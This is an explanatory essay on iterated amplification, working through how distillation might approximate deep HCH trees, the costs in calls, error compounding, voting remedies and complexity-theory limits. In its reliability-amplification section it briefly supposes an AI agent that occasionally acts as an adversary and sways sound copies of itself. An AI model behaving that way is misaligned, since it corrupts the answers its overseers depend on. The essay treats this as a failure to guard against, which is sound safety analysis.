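# How distillation is meant to give iterated amplification the depth of HCH without running a deep tree

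## The claim: a shallow tree plus training in place of a deep tree

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that no person could answer, or even grade, unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in blog posts from 2016 on and tested it with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. Ordinary training needs a source of right answers, such as a program that scores games of Go or a person who labels photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or designing a transit system, for which neither a program nor a person can supply a usable training signal in reasonable time. Iterated amplification builds the answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. Its ideal version is an imaginary tree of people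 far too large to assemble, and the hope is that training can replace most of that tree.

### HCH, and why nobody can run it

The standard definition of HCH is in Christiano's LessWrong post *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which he first published in January 2016. It describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym contains itself. Christiano offered it as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

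One reader of the post, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the chain ends. If every Hugh passes on the question he received, the copies pile up and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that avoids this. Each Hugh answers his question if he can, and otherwise splits it into smaller questions and sends each to its own copy. For example, a Hugh trying to prove a conjecture might see that three lemmas would settle it, ask a separate copy to prove each one, and write up the proof once he has their answers. Each copy sees little beyond the question he received and the answers to the questions he asked. The definition of HCH alone does not guarantee this behaviour. In the same thread, paulfchristiano conceded that HCH has no unique answer when questions lead back to one another in a circle.

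A finite version of HCH is easier to reason about. Suppose there are d levels of subquestions below the original question, and each person asks b subquestions (b is the branching factor), except those on the lowest level, who answer unaided. The tree then needs 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ people. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the non-profit research organisation Ought, instead lets an algorithm call on a human worker at most n times in total, for 15 minutes each time. HCH is the case in which n has no bound.

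The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine being solved by a ten-level tree in which each person had one day to think and could make ten queries to the next level. Christiano replied that it might be in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". He hedged the guess heavily, saying that it depended on the human, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. The guess also assumed that people in the tree could pass pointers, which are references to a large object, such as a book or a long list, that people can hand on without reading the object itself. Cousin_it answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would actually do all day, but nobody in the thread answered that question.

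Christiano had been more guarded about nearly the same case in *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), an essay he wrote in October 2016. He imagines people who have never met calculus, each working for one day, who must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory within the day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across a great many people who could still write individual sentences that get the physics right. He thought this sounded like a hard problem. The 10-by-10 example is best read as one informed person's guess about what depth could achieve.

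Ten levels in total means the original question plus nine levels of subquestions, so d is 9, b is 10, and the sum comes to 1,111,111,111 people. If each works for a day, one answer takes about three million years of work. One more level would take eleven billion people, more than are alive. Copies of a computer model would be cheaper than people, but each additional level would still multiply the total cost by about ten.

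### One level at a time

Iterated amplification avoids the computation of a deep tree by running only one level of subquestions and using a trained model in place of the levels below. The coordinator, written H, splits a question into subquestions and combines the answers. H can be a human, a program or another model. The agent, written X, is the model in training, and X(n) is the agent after n rounds.

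To follow the procedure, it helps to distinguish training a model from running it. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called its weights. Running the model produces an answer to a question but leaves the weights unchanged, so the next run keeps nothing from the last. Training uses examples of questions with the desired answers to adjust the weights, a little at a time, until the model's own answers come closer to the examples. This takes a lot of computation, but it is done once and every later run benefits from it.

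Christiano illustrates the first step with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. In his example, the agent doesn't know the answer when asked directly, so the coordinator asks it three easier questions. The agent answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, that 360 grams of salt dissolve in a litre, and that two kilograms of sugar do. The coordinator compares the two figures and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble. The coordinator and three calls to a weak agent have produced an answer that one call could not. This step is called amplification, and Amplify(H, X) denotes the combined system.

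The combined system is slow. Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition*, a research grant abstract, describes the human with calls to the agent as a "resourceful (but slow) overseer". Distillation removes the slowness. The coordinator and the agent work through many questions, and the agent is then trained on pairs of question and final answer, such as "salt or sugar?" and "sugar, about six times", without the three subquestions. If the training succeeds, the new agent, X(1), gives the answer in one call, and can also compare substances that were not among the examples. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round.

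In the next round, the coordinator can delegate harder questions. Suppose the task is now to rank salt, sugar and baking soda. The full tree has thirteen nodes: the ranking itself, three pairwise comparisons, and three simpler questions for each comparison. But X(1) can make a comparison in one call, so the coordinator asks for three comparisons and puts the results in order, without asking the nine simpler questions. Training on many such rankings yields X(2), which should produce a ranking in one call, and the coordinator can then use rankings to answer harder questions. An agent that starts with random answers takes longer to reach this stage, because its earliest training can only teach it what the coordinator can answer alone.

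The final answer in each training pair is only the best that the combined system could do. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the user combining the simpler answers into a guess, which the training of the next system treats as an approximation of the correct answer. There is no answer key, and there could hardly be one for a question like which of two transit plans is better. A coordinator might ask the agent about costs, risks, and how well each plan serves different groups of riders, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each consideration. Christiano and colleagues want the agent to learn those value judgments along with the facts, and it can learn them only from how the coordinator combines the subanswers.

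They also say explicitly that the trained agent need not follow the tree's steps. The agent learns from final answers, so it can reach them by a completely different route, including rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently is often much less efficient than considering it whole. If all goes well, they write, the finished agent "approximates" the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

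### Executed depth and effective depth

We need two senses of depth to measure how well one system "approximates" another. Executed depth is the number of levels of subquestions a system actually runs when it answers a question. A single call has executed depth 0, even if the model writes a long chain of thought (intermediate steps in text) before its answer. The coordinator with its three questions about solubility has executed depth 1, and the 10-by-10 tree has executed depth 9. Anyone with a log of the calls can determine a system's executed depth.

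Effective depth is a working term, not an established one. A trained agent's effective depth on a stated set of questions is the depth of the executed tree whose answers the agent matches in one call. If X(2) ranks kitchen powders in one call as well as the thirteen-node tree does, its effective depth on such rankings is 2, while its executed depth is 0. The definition includes the set of questions because the same agent might match a tree of depth 2 on solubility but fail to match a tree of depth 1 on contract law. The definition suits a method that discards the tree because it compares only answers, regardless of how the agent got them.

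The depth of tree that a distilled agent can match is harder to measure than the depth of the tree actually run. The test questions must be ones where depth makes a difference. If a tree of depth 1 already answers them all correctly, a deeper tree will give the same answers, and matching those answers is no evidence of the agent's depth. A worse difficulty is that nobody can run a tree at the depths that make HCH attractive, so researchers can't compare the agent with it directly. They have to use problems whose answers they can compute by some other means, or measure shallow trees and extrapolate.

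The claim is that effective depth can rise with each round, even though the coordinator never runs more than one level of subquestions during training and the finished agent runs none.

### What has to hold

Four things must be true for that to work:

- Gain: the coordinator with several calls to the agent answers better than one call to the agent does.
- Transfer: training passes this improvement on to a single call.
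- Repetition: gain and transfer both continue, round after round.
- Fixed cost: the price of a single call stays about the same throughout.

Christiano and colleagues call gain the key assumption, but they require only that the collaboration help at all, however inefficiently. If ten copies of the agent together do 10% better than one copy, they still supply something worth learning from. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to organise than a team of people, because the copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite such problems. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy. A firm's employees keep what they learn from one month to the next, whereas each call to the agent starts with only the question it gets. This is the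 same difficulty that cousin_it raised about calculus in a day.

Even when amplification improves on the current agent, training may not transfer that gain to the next one. The coordinator has the subanswers in front of it when it answers, but the trained agent must answer without them, in a single call, and on questions it never saw in training. Some of the gain is usually lost. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a round as two steps forward and one step back, because the newly trained agent is stronger than the old agent but much weaker than the amplified system it learned from.

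*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview that Christiano reviewed in part, states that a round is worth running only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. This condition may hold in the first round and fail in the tenth, because the questions get harder and the agent has more to absorb, while the coordinator is still the same person with one day to think. Judging whether the condition can hold over many rounds requires the induction argument and experiments that run the loop more than once.

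Fixed compute per call still needs checking, even though it looks like the safest of the four because training changes a network's weights and not its size. A model that writes a chain of thought can get better answers by writing more text, and a call that runs to ten times the length uses more compute. If an agent kept up with deeper and deeper trees only by writing longer and longer answers, it would have moved the tree's compute into the call.

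A result may support one of the four parts of the claim without supporting the others. This becomes a practical problem with self-calling systems, which are language models that send subquestions to copies of themselves while they answer. In their inference-only form, they run a tree with fixed weights and return the answer at the top, with no training. Ought's scheme for human workers had the same structure, with people at every node and no model learning from them. Such a system resembles HCH more closely than a distilled agent does, because it runs the tree. But distillation is meant to avoid running a deep tree, so it is unclear what the system's successes show about distillation.

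## The argument by induction, its cost and its errors

A short proof by induction shows that effective depth rises by one level per round if training is perfect. Real training is imperfect, but the proof still shows which assumptions the method depends on. Small changes to the proof also show how many resources the procedure needs and how fast its errors can multiply.

### The induction

Let HCH(n) be the finite tree with n levels of subquestions below the original question. HCH(0) is the human H answering alone, and HCH(n+1) is H with access to HCH(n), written Amplify(H, HCH(n)). In the parallel series of agents, X(0) imitates H alone, and X(n+1) is trained on the answers of Amplify(H, X(n)).

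Suppose that training is exact, so that each new agent gives in one call the same answer as the amplified system it learned from. Then X(n) answers as HCH(n) does, for every n. This is true at the start, since X(0) answers as H does and HCH(0) is H. Now suppose it is true for some n. The coordinator sees only answers, and the answers of X(n) and HCH(n) are the same, so Amplify(H, X(n)) gives the same answers as Amplify(H, HCH(n)), which is HCH(n+1). Exact training passes those answers on to X(n+1). A match at one level therefore produces a match at the next. (If H would answer the same question differently on different days, "the same answer" has to mean the same answers with the same probabilities.)

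*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) gives the example of long multiplication. A hypothetical model can already add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten, and it learns from demonstrations how to break a product into easier products. In the first round it works out 4 × 19 as 4 × 10 plus 4 × 9, and training on many such results lets it give products of this size in one call. It can then use these products to work out 84 × 19, and after another round of training it can use 84 × 19 as a step towards 384 × 19. No one ever has to expand 384 × 19 down to single digits. Evans and colleagues conclude that if training works perfectly every time, the model can eventually solve any task in the series with a single call.

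Their conclusion is about solving tasks correctly, and it requires the starting answers and demonstrated steps to be correct. The induction for HCH concerns only whether X matches HCH. If H always forgets to carry a digit, HCH(10) makes the same error, and a perfectly trained X(10) reproduces it.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Donovan gave his impression (*All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*) that the agent at step x has the capabilities of an HCH tree of depth x, provided the learning system is arbitrarily capable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this sounded right to him, but warned that "depth" applies only to the standard version of the method, in which the coordinator delegates to copies of the agent in a tree. If the coordinator can ask only one question of one copy, the result approximates a chain. If amplification consists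 of giving the agent more and more facts, there are no subquestions and the system looks nothing like HCH. The agent might still become more capable every round, but the number of rounds would not correspond to a depth.

In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, paulfchristiano carries out the induction without a trained model. He starts from a policy that always outputs nothing. Amplifying it gives H working from scratch, and amplifying again gives H with access to H. Every later policy in the series also reduces to a computation that calls only H, which is simple to write down but takes an exponential amount of computation to run. Under some assumptions that he does not spell out, the series converges to a fixed point, a policy very similar to HCH that further amplification leaves unchanged. Distillation reduces the computation each step takes but does not change this fixed point.

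Separate, numbered rounds are an idealisation. Christiano and colleagues generated answers and trained on them in parallel, so the amplified system was always modestly ahead and the agent, in their words, "chases this moving target". This way, the agent learns to answer easy questions well while it is still bad at hard ones, and training doesn't finish X(3) before starting on X(4).

### What the induction assumes

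Exact imitation is the least realistic premise. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the procedure leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would require infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Those are the requirements for matching an infinite tree on every possible question. Matching HCH(10) on contract law would take much less, because the agent has to be right only about contract law and the subquestions that arise from breaking its questions down. But ordinary training seldom brings the error rate to zero even on a narrow subject.

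The agent must also have practised the questions that the coordinator will ask it. Christiano and colleagues state that the training questions have to cover the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. A training set for ranking kitchen powders must therefore include comparisons, and the simpler questions that those comparisons depend on, or the coordinator will ask for comparisons that the agent has never learned to make. In their 2018 experiment, the researchers could write down a suitable mix of questions in advance. For a realistic subject, the system's designer would start with the questions of real interest and have to construct the rest. The mix also affects what the agent becomes good at, since a network of limited size fits the common questions best.

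Coverage is hard to arrange because subquestions depend on earlier answers. A coordinator who hears that a powder reacts with water will ask a different question from one who hears that it dissolves. As the agent improves, it gives the coordinator new answers, which prompt new kinds of subquestion.

The induction does not require H to be a good coordinator. If H ignored every subanswer, X(10) would still match HCH(10), but both would be only as capable as H alone. Depth can also fail to help, less obviously, when H splits questions badly. Suppose that H, when asked for 100 + 100, always asks for 2 × 100, and when asked for 2 × 100, always asks for 100 + 100. Then the answer at the top is whatever the person at the bottom guesses, however deep the tree is. Extra depth is useful only if H's help adds something at every level.

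paulfchristiano defines reachability to study when help stops adding anything. He fixes a class of policies that people can run efficiently, for example everything that a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy is reachable if a chain of policies leads to it in which each one is no better than the amplification of the one before. This allows for imperfect training, because the next policy may be worse than the amplified system. An obstruction divides the class into a lower and an upper part such that no amplification of a policy in the lower part is as good as any policy in the upper part. Further rounds cannot get from the lower part to the upper part, however accurate the training.

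In a comment on the essay's definition, Chris_Leong pointed out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so knowing that some chain exists doesn't tell a developer which agent to train next. The essay defines "better" as at least as good in any situation likely to arise. Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested judging policies by their average over the expected situations, but admitted that this standard is much weaker. Under that standard, a newly distilled agent might beat its predecessor on average while doing worse on one kind of comparison, and the next round might depend on those comparisons.

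### Counting the calls

Suppose each question leads to five subquestions and the tree has ten levels below the top question. Running the whole tree takes 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,031 calls for one answer, and the same number again for the next question.

Suppose that iterated amplification uses 100,000 training questions per round. Each question takes six calls, one by the coordinator and five by the agent. Ten rounds take 10 × 100,000 × 6 = 6 million calls, plus 100,000 answers from H alone to train X(0). This is about half the number of calls the tree needs for a single answer, and once training is done, the agent answers each question in one call.

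With b subquestions per question, d levels and m training questions per round, the tree takes (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) calls per answer, and producing the training data takes d × m × (b + 1) calls in total. An extra level multiplies the number of calls per answer in the tree by about five but adds only 600,000 calls to the total for the training data.

| Levels of subquestions | Calls per answer, running the tree | Calls to produce all training data | Answers after which training is cheaper |
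|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 1.8 million | about 11,600 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3 million | about 770 |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 6 million | 1 |
| 20 | about 119 trillion | 12 million | 1 |

Someone with a few thousand questions would do better to run a three-level tree than to train a model. A twenty-level tree is too large to run, but training is still feasible, if it works.

Distillation saves computation partly by reusing answers. A tree of depth 10 has 9,765,625 questions on its lowest level, and many of them may be the same question repeated in different branches. Running the tree means answering each copy from scratch. Dynamic programming, a long-established programming technique, avoids such repetition by storing each answer the first time it is computed. Christiano and colleagues describe their method and its relatives as analogous to dynamic programming, with a neural network in place of the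 table of stored answers.

If the questions on the lowest level are mostly different from one another, reusing answers can't explain why so few calls are needed. The agent has practised on 100,000 such questions and must generalise from them to answer millions of others correctly. The low figure of 6 million calls is therefore right only if 100,000 examples are enough to learn from, which depends on the subject and the network and can't be settled by arithmetic.

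Christiano and colleagues report that ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples for the simple algorithms they studied. If every round needed 20 million, ten rounds would take 1.2 billion calls, 200 times the original estimate. A ten-level tree would use that many calls to produce about 98 answers, so distillation would still soon use fewer calls overall.

The count also leaves out the computation needed to update the weights. In the 2018 experiment, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on ready-made correct answers, because the answers had to be generated too. This suggests that generating an answer and learning from it took roughly equal computation there, so including the updates would about double the total. The ratio could differ elsewhere, because the agent in that experiment processed a problem's background facts once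 and reused that work for many questions, so the extra calls took little computation.

Human labour is a greater expense. Ten rounds of 100,000 questions require a million answers from H. At 15 minutes each, the time Ought allows a worker in its version of the scheme, H would need 250,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues reduced this labour by training a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, which took only tens of thousands of examples. They had to keep updating this model throughout training because the agent kept changing, which changed the subanswers H had to respond to. The second model saves most of the human labour, but it is another imitation that may be inexact.

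### How errors grow

Let e(n) be the share of questions on which X(n) differs from HCH(n), and let ε be the share on which a newly trained agent differs from the amplified system it learned from. An error here is an answer that differs from HCH(n)'s, whether or not HCH(n)'s answer is true.

X(n+1) can go wrong because training failed to reproduce the amplified answer, which happens on a share ε of questions. Or the amplified answer was already wrong because at least one of the b subanswers was wrong, which happens on at most b × e(n) of them. In the worst case every wrong subanswer ruins the final answer, so

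e(n+1) ≤ ε + b × e(n).

Suppose ε is 0.1%, which would be excellent for most kinds of training, and b is 5. X(0) starts with an error of 0.1%. The bound then rises to 0.6% after the first round, 3.1% after the second, 15.6% after the third and 78.1% after the fourth. After the fifth it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error.

These figures are 0.1% multiplied by 1, 6, 31, 156 and 781, the numbers of nodes in trees of depth 0 to 4. So the distilled agent has the same worst-case error bound as a tree with a 0.1% chance of failure at every node, even though most of those nodes never run. Distillation avoids exponential growth in computation, but this bound still grows exponentially with depth. To guarantee an error of at most 1% at depth 10, ε would have to be below about one in 1.2 billion.

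An error bound above 100% does not prove that the agent fails, but if mistakes were independent and each one ruined every answer that depended on it, the agent would get 54% of questions wrong after the fourth round and 98% after the fifth. Those figures also assume that the agent makes mistakes no more often on the coordinator's subquestions than on its training questions. Evans and colleagues expect larger errors on inputs unlike the training examples, and they point out that learning from the model's own answers is generally harder than learning from correct ones.

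A wrong subanswer need not make the final answer wrong. If the agent reports that only two grams of sugar dissolve in a litre of water, a coordinator who knows that sugar is far more soluble will ask again. Some errors also don't affect the result, such as a small error in one figure when comparing two substances, one of which is six times more soluble than the other. Let k be the average number of wrong final answers caused by each wrong subanswer, multiplied by the number of subquestions per question. Then e(n+1) is about ε + k × e(n).

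The error rate levels off only if k is below 1. With five subquestions and a coordinator who lets one wrong subanswer in ten spoil the result, k is 0.5, so each error in one round causes half an error, on average, in the next. The error rate then settles at ε/(1 − k), which is 0.2% when ε is 0.1%. At k = 1 the error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a round and reaches 1.1% after ten rounds. At k = 1.1 it reaches 1.9% after ten rounds, which many users could accept. At k = 2 the estimate passes 100% before the tenth round.

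There is no general reason to expect k to stay the same from round to round. Early on, the coordinator receives subanswers about everyday facts and can spot absurd ones. By the tenth round, the subanswers concern matters that no person could judge unaided, since amplification is meant to reach such matters. The coordinator can ask the agent to check its own work, but the checking agent has the same training as the agent that made the mistake. Only measurements of accuracy at different depths, like those of the 2018 experiment, can establish k for a given subject.

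### Voting, checking and reliability amplification

Engineers have a standard remedy for unreliable parts, which is to run several and take the majority answer. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed it for computing machines. His basic component, a majority gate, outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. Schulman (2003) gives the chance of a wrong output. If each input is wrong independently with probability a, and the gate itself misfires with probability δ, the chance is

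(1 − δ)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + δ((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

When the inputs are wrong 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 0.03% of the time with a perfect gate and about 0.13% of the time with a gate that misfires 0.1% of the time. If the gate misfires at least one time in six, the output is less reliable than the inputs, for any inputs better than a coin toss. Sun (2025) proves that majority gates with more inputs have a similar threshold.

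In amplification, the coordinator could ask every subquestion three times and take the majority answer. If the agent's mistakes were independent, a subanswer would be wrong with a probability of about 3e(n)², and the worst-case bound would become roughly ε + 15e(n)². With a training error ε of 0.1% per round, the error would settle just above 0.1%, and it would still level off with ε as high as about 1.7%. Each training question would take 16 calls instead of six, so the ten rounds would take 16 million calls.

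However, the three calls go to the same agent, with the same weights, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time overall. If it has an independent 1% chance of error on each call, voting reduces the error rate to 0.03%. If it has instead learned something false about one question in a hundred, it gives the same wrong answer all three times and the error rate stays at 1%. On a question that the agent gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65%.

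Distillation mostly produces learned mistakes. An agent that saw too few examples about calcium salts, or that found a rule of thumb which fails for them, will get them wrong every time. The next agent trains on amplified answers that contain the mistake and cannot distinguish it from a correct answer. The coordinator might do better by reaching the same answer through different subquestions, for example by asking for a substance's solubility in one branch and how much of it is left undissolved in a glass in another. This helps only to the extent that the branches fail for different reasons. Evans and colleagues listed as an open question whether some way of splitting problems makes the model more robust to errors.

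They also suggest using the fast agent only where it is trustworthy. If the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the system can accept its confident answers and run the slower amplified process for the rest. This check doesn't catch answers that are confident but wrong. In their simplest version, the slow process makes a fixed maximum number of calls. If the system instead applies the same rule to every subquestion, the number of calls depends on how often the agent is unsure. With five subquestions and an agent that is unsure about one question in ten at every level, an answer takes 2.2 calls on average. If the agent is unsure about half the questions, an answer at depth 10 takes about 19,000 calls, so the system is again running part of a deep tree.

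Christiano had written about a related problem in October 2016. Amplification combines many decisions, so if an answer draws on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being badly wrong, about one answer in ten is bad. His remedy, reliability amplification, is meant to turn a policy that usually works into a much more reliable one. He was thinking of an agent that almost always behaves well but acts as an adversary with a small probability ε.

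The scheme takes three copies of the agent, each of which is bad with probability ε, and lets them talk. Each then proposes an action, all three vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three copies are sound, the outcome is sound. Two bad copies would make the scheme fail, but the probability of that is only of order ε². Exactly one copy is bad with probability about 3ε, so the failure rate depends mainly on this case. If the two sound copies can't recognise good proposals at all, the bad one wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is still about ε. If they do even somewhat better than chance, the failure rate falls, and repeating the procedure lowers it further.

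Christiano acknowledged that this is harder than voting in a circuit. A circuit's answer is either right or wrong, but an agent may have many acceptable answers to choose from. If it picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and sound copies can't agree with each other, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may also sway them. And criticising proposals takes time that the copies could spend on the question, so the gain in reliability comes with some loss of capability.

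Christiano expressed the balance between reliability and capability as an inequality. If one application of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and reduces capability by Δ, and one capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′, then restoring the original failure rate takes log R′/log R applications. The whole process therefore produces a net gain in capability if Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R. For example, if capability amplification makes failures ten times as common and each application of reliability amplification cuts them to a third, about 2.1 applications are needed per capability amplification, and each must remove less than half of the capability added. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though far from certain, that a workable combination exists. If none does, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build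 a powerful agent out of weak ones.

Even if it works, reliability amplification addresses only part of the objection from compounding errors, because it assumes that the probability of failure is small on every input. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause bad behaviour as a separate problem, security amplification. The mistakes an agent learns in distillation fall under security amplification because they are specific to certain questions.

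### One large amplification instead

If repeated distillation compounds errors, one alternative is to distill only once, after a single, very large amplification, as a commenter on LessWrong proposed. A model would learn to imitate people, and enough of these imitations working together, perhaps the equivalent of 100 or 1,000 top researchers, might solve anything that iterated amplification could. If running them all took too much compute, another model could learn to approximate the outcome, much as a simulation of gravity treats a distant cluster of stars as one mass.

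The proposal is feasible for a group of 1,000, where 100,000 training answers take 100 million calls at one call per member. For a tree of depth 10, the same number of answers takes 1.2 trillion calls, about 200,000 times as many as the ten small rounds. The commenter acknowledged that producing exact outputs of a large computation as training data would take a lot of computation, and hoped that a model could learn to approximate large computations by practising on smaller ones. This resembles iterated amplification, which also uses smaller computations to reach the answers of larger ones, but the commenter gave no procedure for moving from one to the next.

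Errors also compound in the single step unless real people fill every position, because imitations make mistakes too. If each imitation in a tree of depth 10 errs with probability ε and any mistake ruins the answer, the worst-case bound is ε times 12,207,031, the same as for ten rounds of distillation. The final distillation adds another ε.

In reply to the commenter, another participant argued that amplification may pull models towards a few stable end points, so that flaws in the original imitation stop mattering. This is the case where k is below 1 and errors shrink on their way up. The participant gave no reason to think that k is below 1, and granted that a stable end point also has to be useful. The participant also argued that the first imitations of people will probably be vague and behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for a short time, so even a large group of them may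 not be much use.

The objection better supports taking larger steps. If the coordinator runs two levels of subquestions in each round, a training question takes 31 calls, and five rounds reach depth 10 for 15.5 million calls. This halves the number of distillations. In the worst case, the error bound falls only from 12.2 million times ε to 10.2 million times ε, but if k is 1 for each level, the final error falls from 1.1% to 0.6%. Larger steps would help more if ε rose from round to round, as it may when an agent of fixed size has to do the work of an ever deeper tree.

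## What a network of fixed size can and cannot take over from a deep tree

If no network of a given size can return in one call what a deep tree returns, then more rounds and better training data can't produce one. Computational complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory they need, have proved that no single network of fixed size, working within a reasonable time, can match deep trees on every question. But they have proved this only for trees far deeper than any that iterated amplification could reach.

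### Time, memory and three classes of problem

The theory measures how the work of answering a yes-or-no question grows with the question's length, n. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME is the class that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of n, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

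P lies inside PSPACE, because a program can't fill more memory than it has time to write. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, because a program with polynomial memory that ran for longer than exponential time would have to return to an earlier state and loop forever. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ. Working out who wins from a given Go position, on boards of any size, is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time program can do it for every position. Most theorists also believe that P differs from PSPACE, and PSPACE from EXPTIME, but nobody has proved either.

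### What one call can compute

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes a text through the same number of layers however long the text is. Within each layer, it processes all positions in parallel, and each position can draw on others. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class inside P. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates and majority gates can solve in a fixed number of layers. Deciding whether a driver can get from one point to another on one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰. Routes get longer as the map grows, but the network gets no more layers. This is unproven because nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ and P are the same, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in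 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

A chain of thought adds successive stages, because the network runs again for each token (a word or part of a word) and can read everything it has written so far. How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that becomes solvable, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey still places such models in TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads a text once with a fixed amount of memory. About n² steps are enough to solve the one-way streets problem. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs that transformers can do these things assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network, but the limits hold without these assumptions.

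Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model polynomially many times is probably impractical. For a question of 1,000 tokens, even a chain of thought with n² steps would be a million tokens long.

With no limit on its chain of thought, a transformer can carry out any computation. One call could therefore match the deepest tree by working through the whole tree in writing, but the amount of computation per call would no longer be fixed.

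Each repetition of a network's layers takes computation, as each written step does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that such looped networks can carry out polynomial-time computations, and can do more than a chain of thought with the same logarithmic number of steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a network which repeats a fixed block of layers r times can do no more than a circuit whose depth is proportional to r. Written steps and repeated layers can both extend what one call computes, but neither takes it beyond P with a polynomial budget.

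### What a tree can compute

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study the same limits for self-calling systems. In their model, a transformer can interrupt its chain of thought to write a subquestion. A copy of the transformer works on the subquestion in a separate context (the text a model can see at one time), and only the answer comes back. Yang and colleagues limit each context to a polynomial length but not the total number of calls. What the system can solve then depends on its executed depth:

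- With no subquestions, it stays within P.
- With a fixed number of levels, it solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.
- With unlimited depth, it solves exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

Adding tools or a more elaborate control program doesn't extend these limits if the tools themselves have similar limits on time and memory.

The result for a fixed number of levels relies on an unusual tree, which is why a single level of subquestions seems very powerful. The tree in the proof has only one level below the top, but that level may contain an exponentially long chain of calls. Each copy carries out part of a long computation and returns a summary of the point it has reached. The system at the top then passes the summary to a new copy, which continues from there. A model that works alone and regularly replaces its old text with a summary can solve the same problems.

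HCH as defined earlier has a fixed branching factor, so its coordinator can't ask exponentially many subquestions. If each node does an amount of work polynomial in the question's length n, a tree with five subquestions per question and ten levels does at most 12,207,031 times the work of one node. This factor is enormous but doesn't grow with n, so the problem stays in P. The depth can even grow with the logarithm of n. At a depth of log₂ n, which is about ten levels for a question of 1,000 characters, the tree has on the order of n^2.3 nodes, which is still polynomial.

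Suppose the question is whether a number N with 2,048 binary digits has a divisor between 2 and its square root. The coordinator can halve the range and give each half to a copy, which halves it again. After about 1,024 levels, each range contains a single candidate, which one division tests. This tree has far more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a computer could work through it one branch at a time with modest memory, because it needs to store only one unfinished node per level. The same method keeps any tree of polynomial depth within PSPACE.

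Reaching EXPTIME takes exponential depth. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a construction for HCH itself, in the version where people can't pass each other pointers. It treats the human as a polynomial-time program and uses the tree to simulate a simple computer. This computer has a strip of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads and changes one cell at a time. The question might be what state the computer is in at step 1,000,000 and which symbol its head is reading. The answer depends only on the state at step 999,999, the symbol then under the head and the symbols on either side, so three subquestions are enough. Even a question about step 2¹⁰⁰ is short, because the number has only 31 digits, but the tree below it has 2¹⁰⁰ levels.

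Yang and colleagues use a similar construction and note that it may need exponential depth. Its running time is worse, because the same subquestions recur in different branches. Simulating T steps can take about 4ᵀ calls, and T is itself exponential in n. Storing and reusing every answer would reduce this to exponential time. Distillation could provide this storage, but it would need exponentially many entries here.

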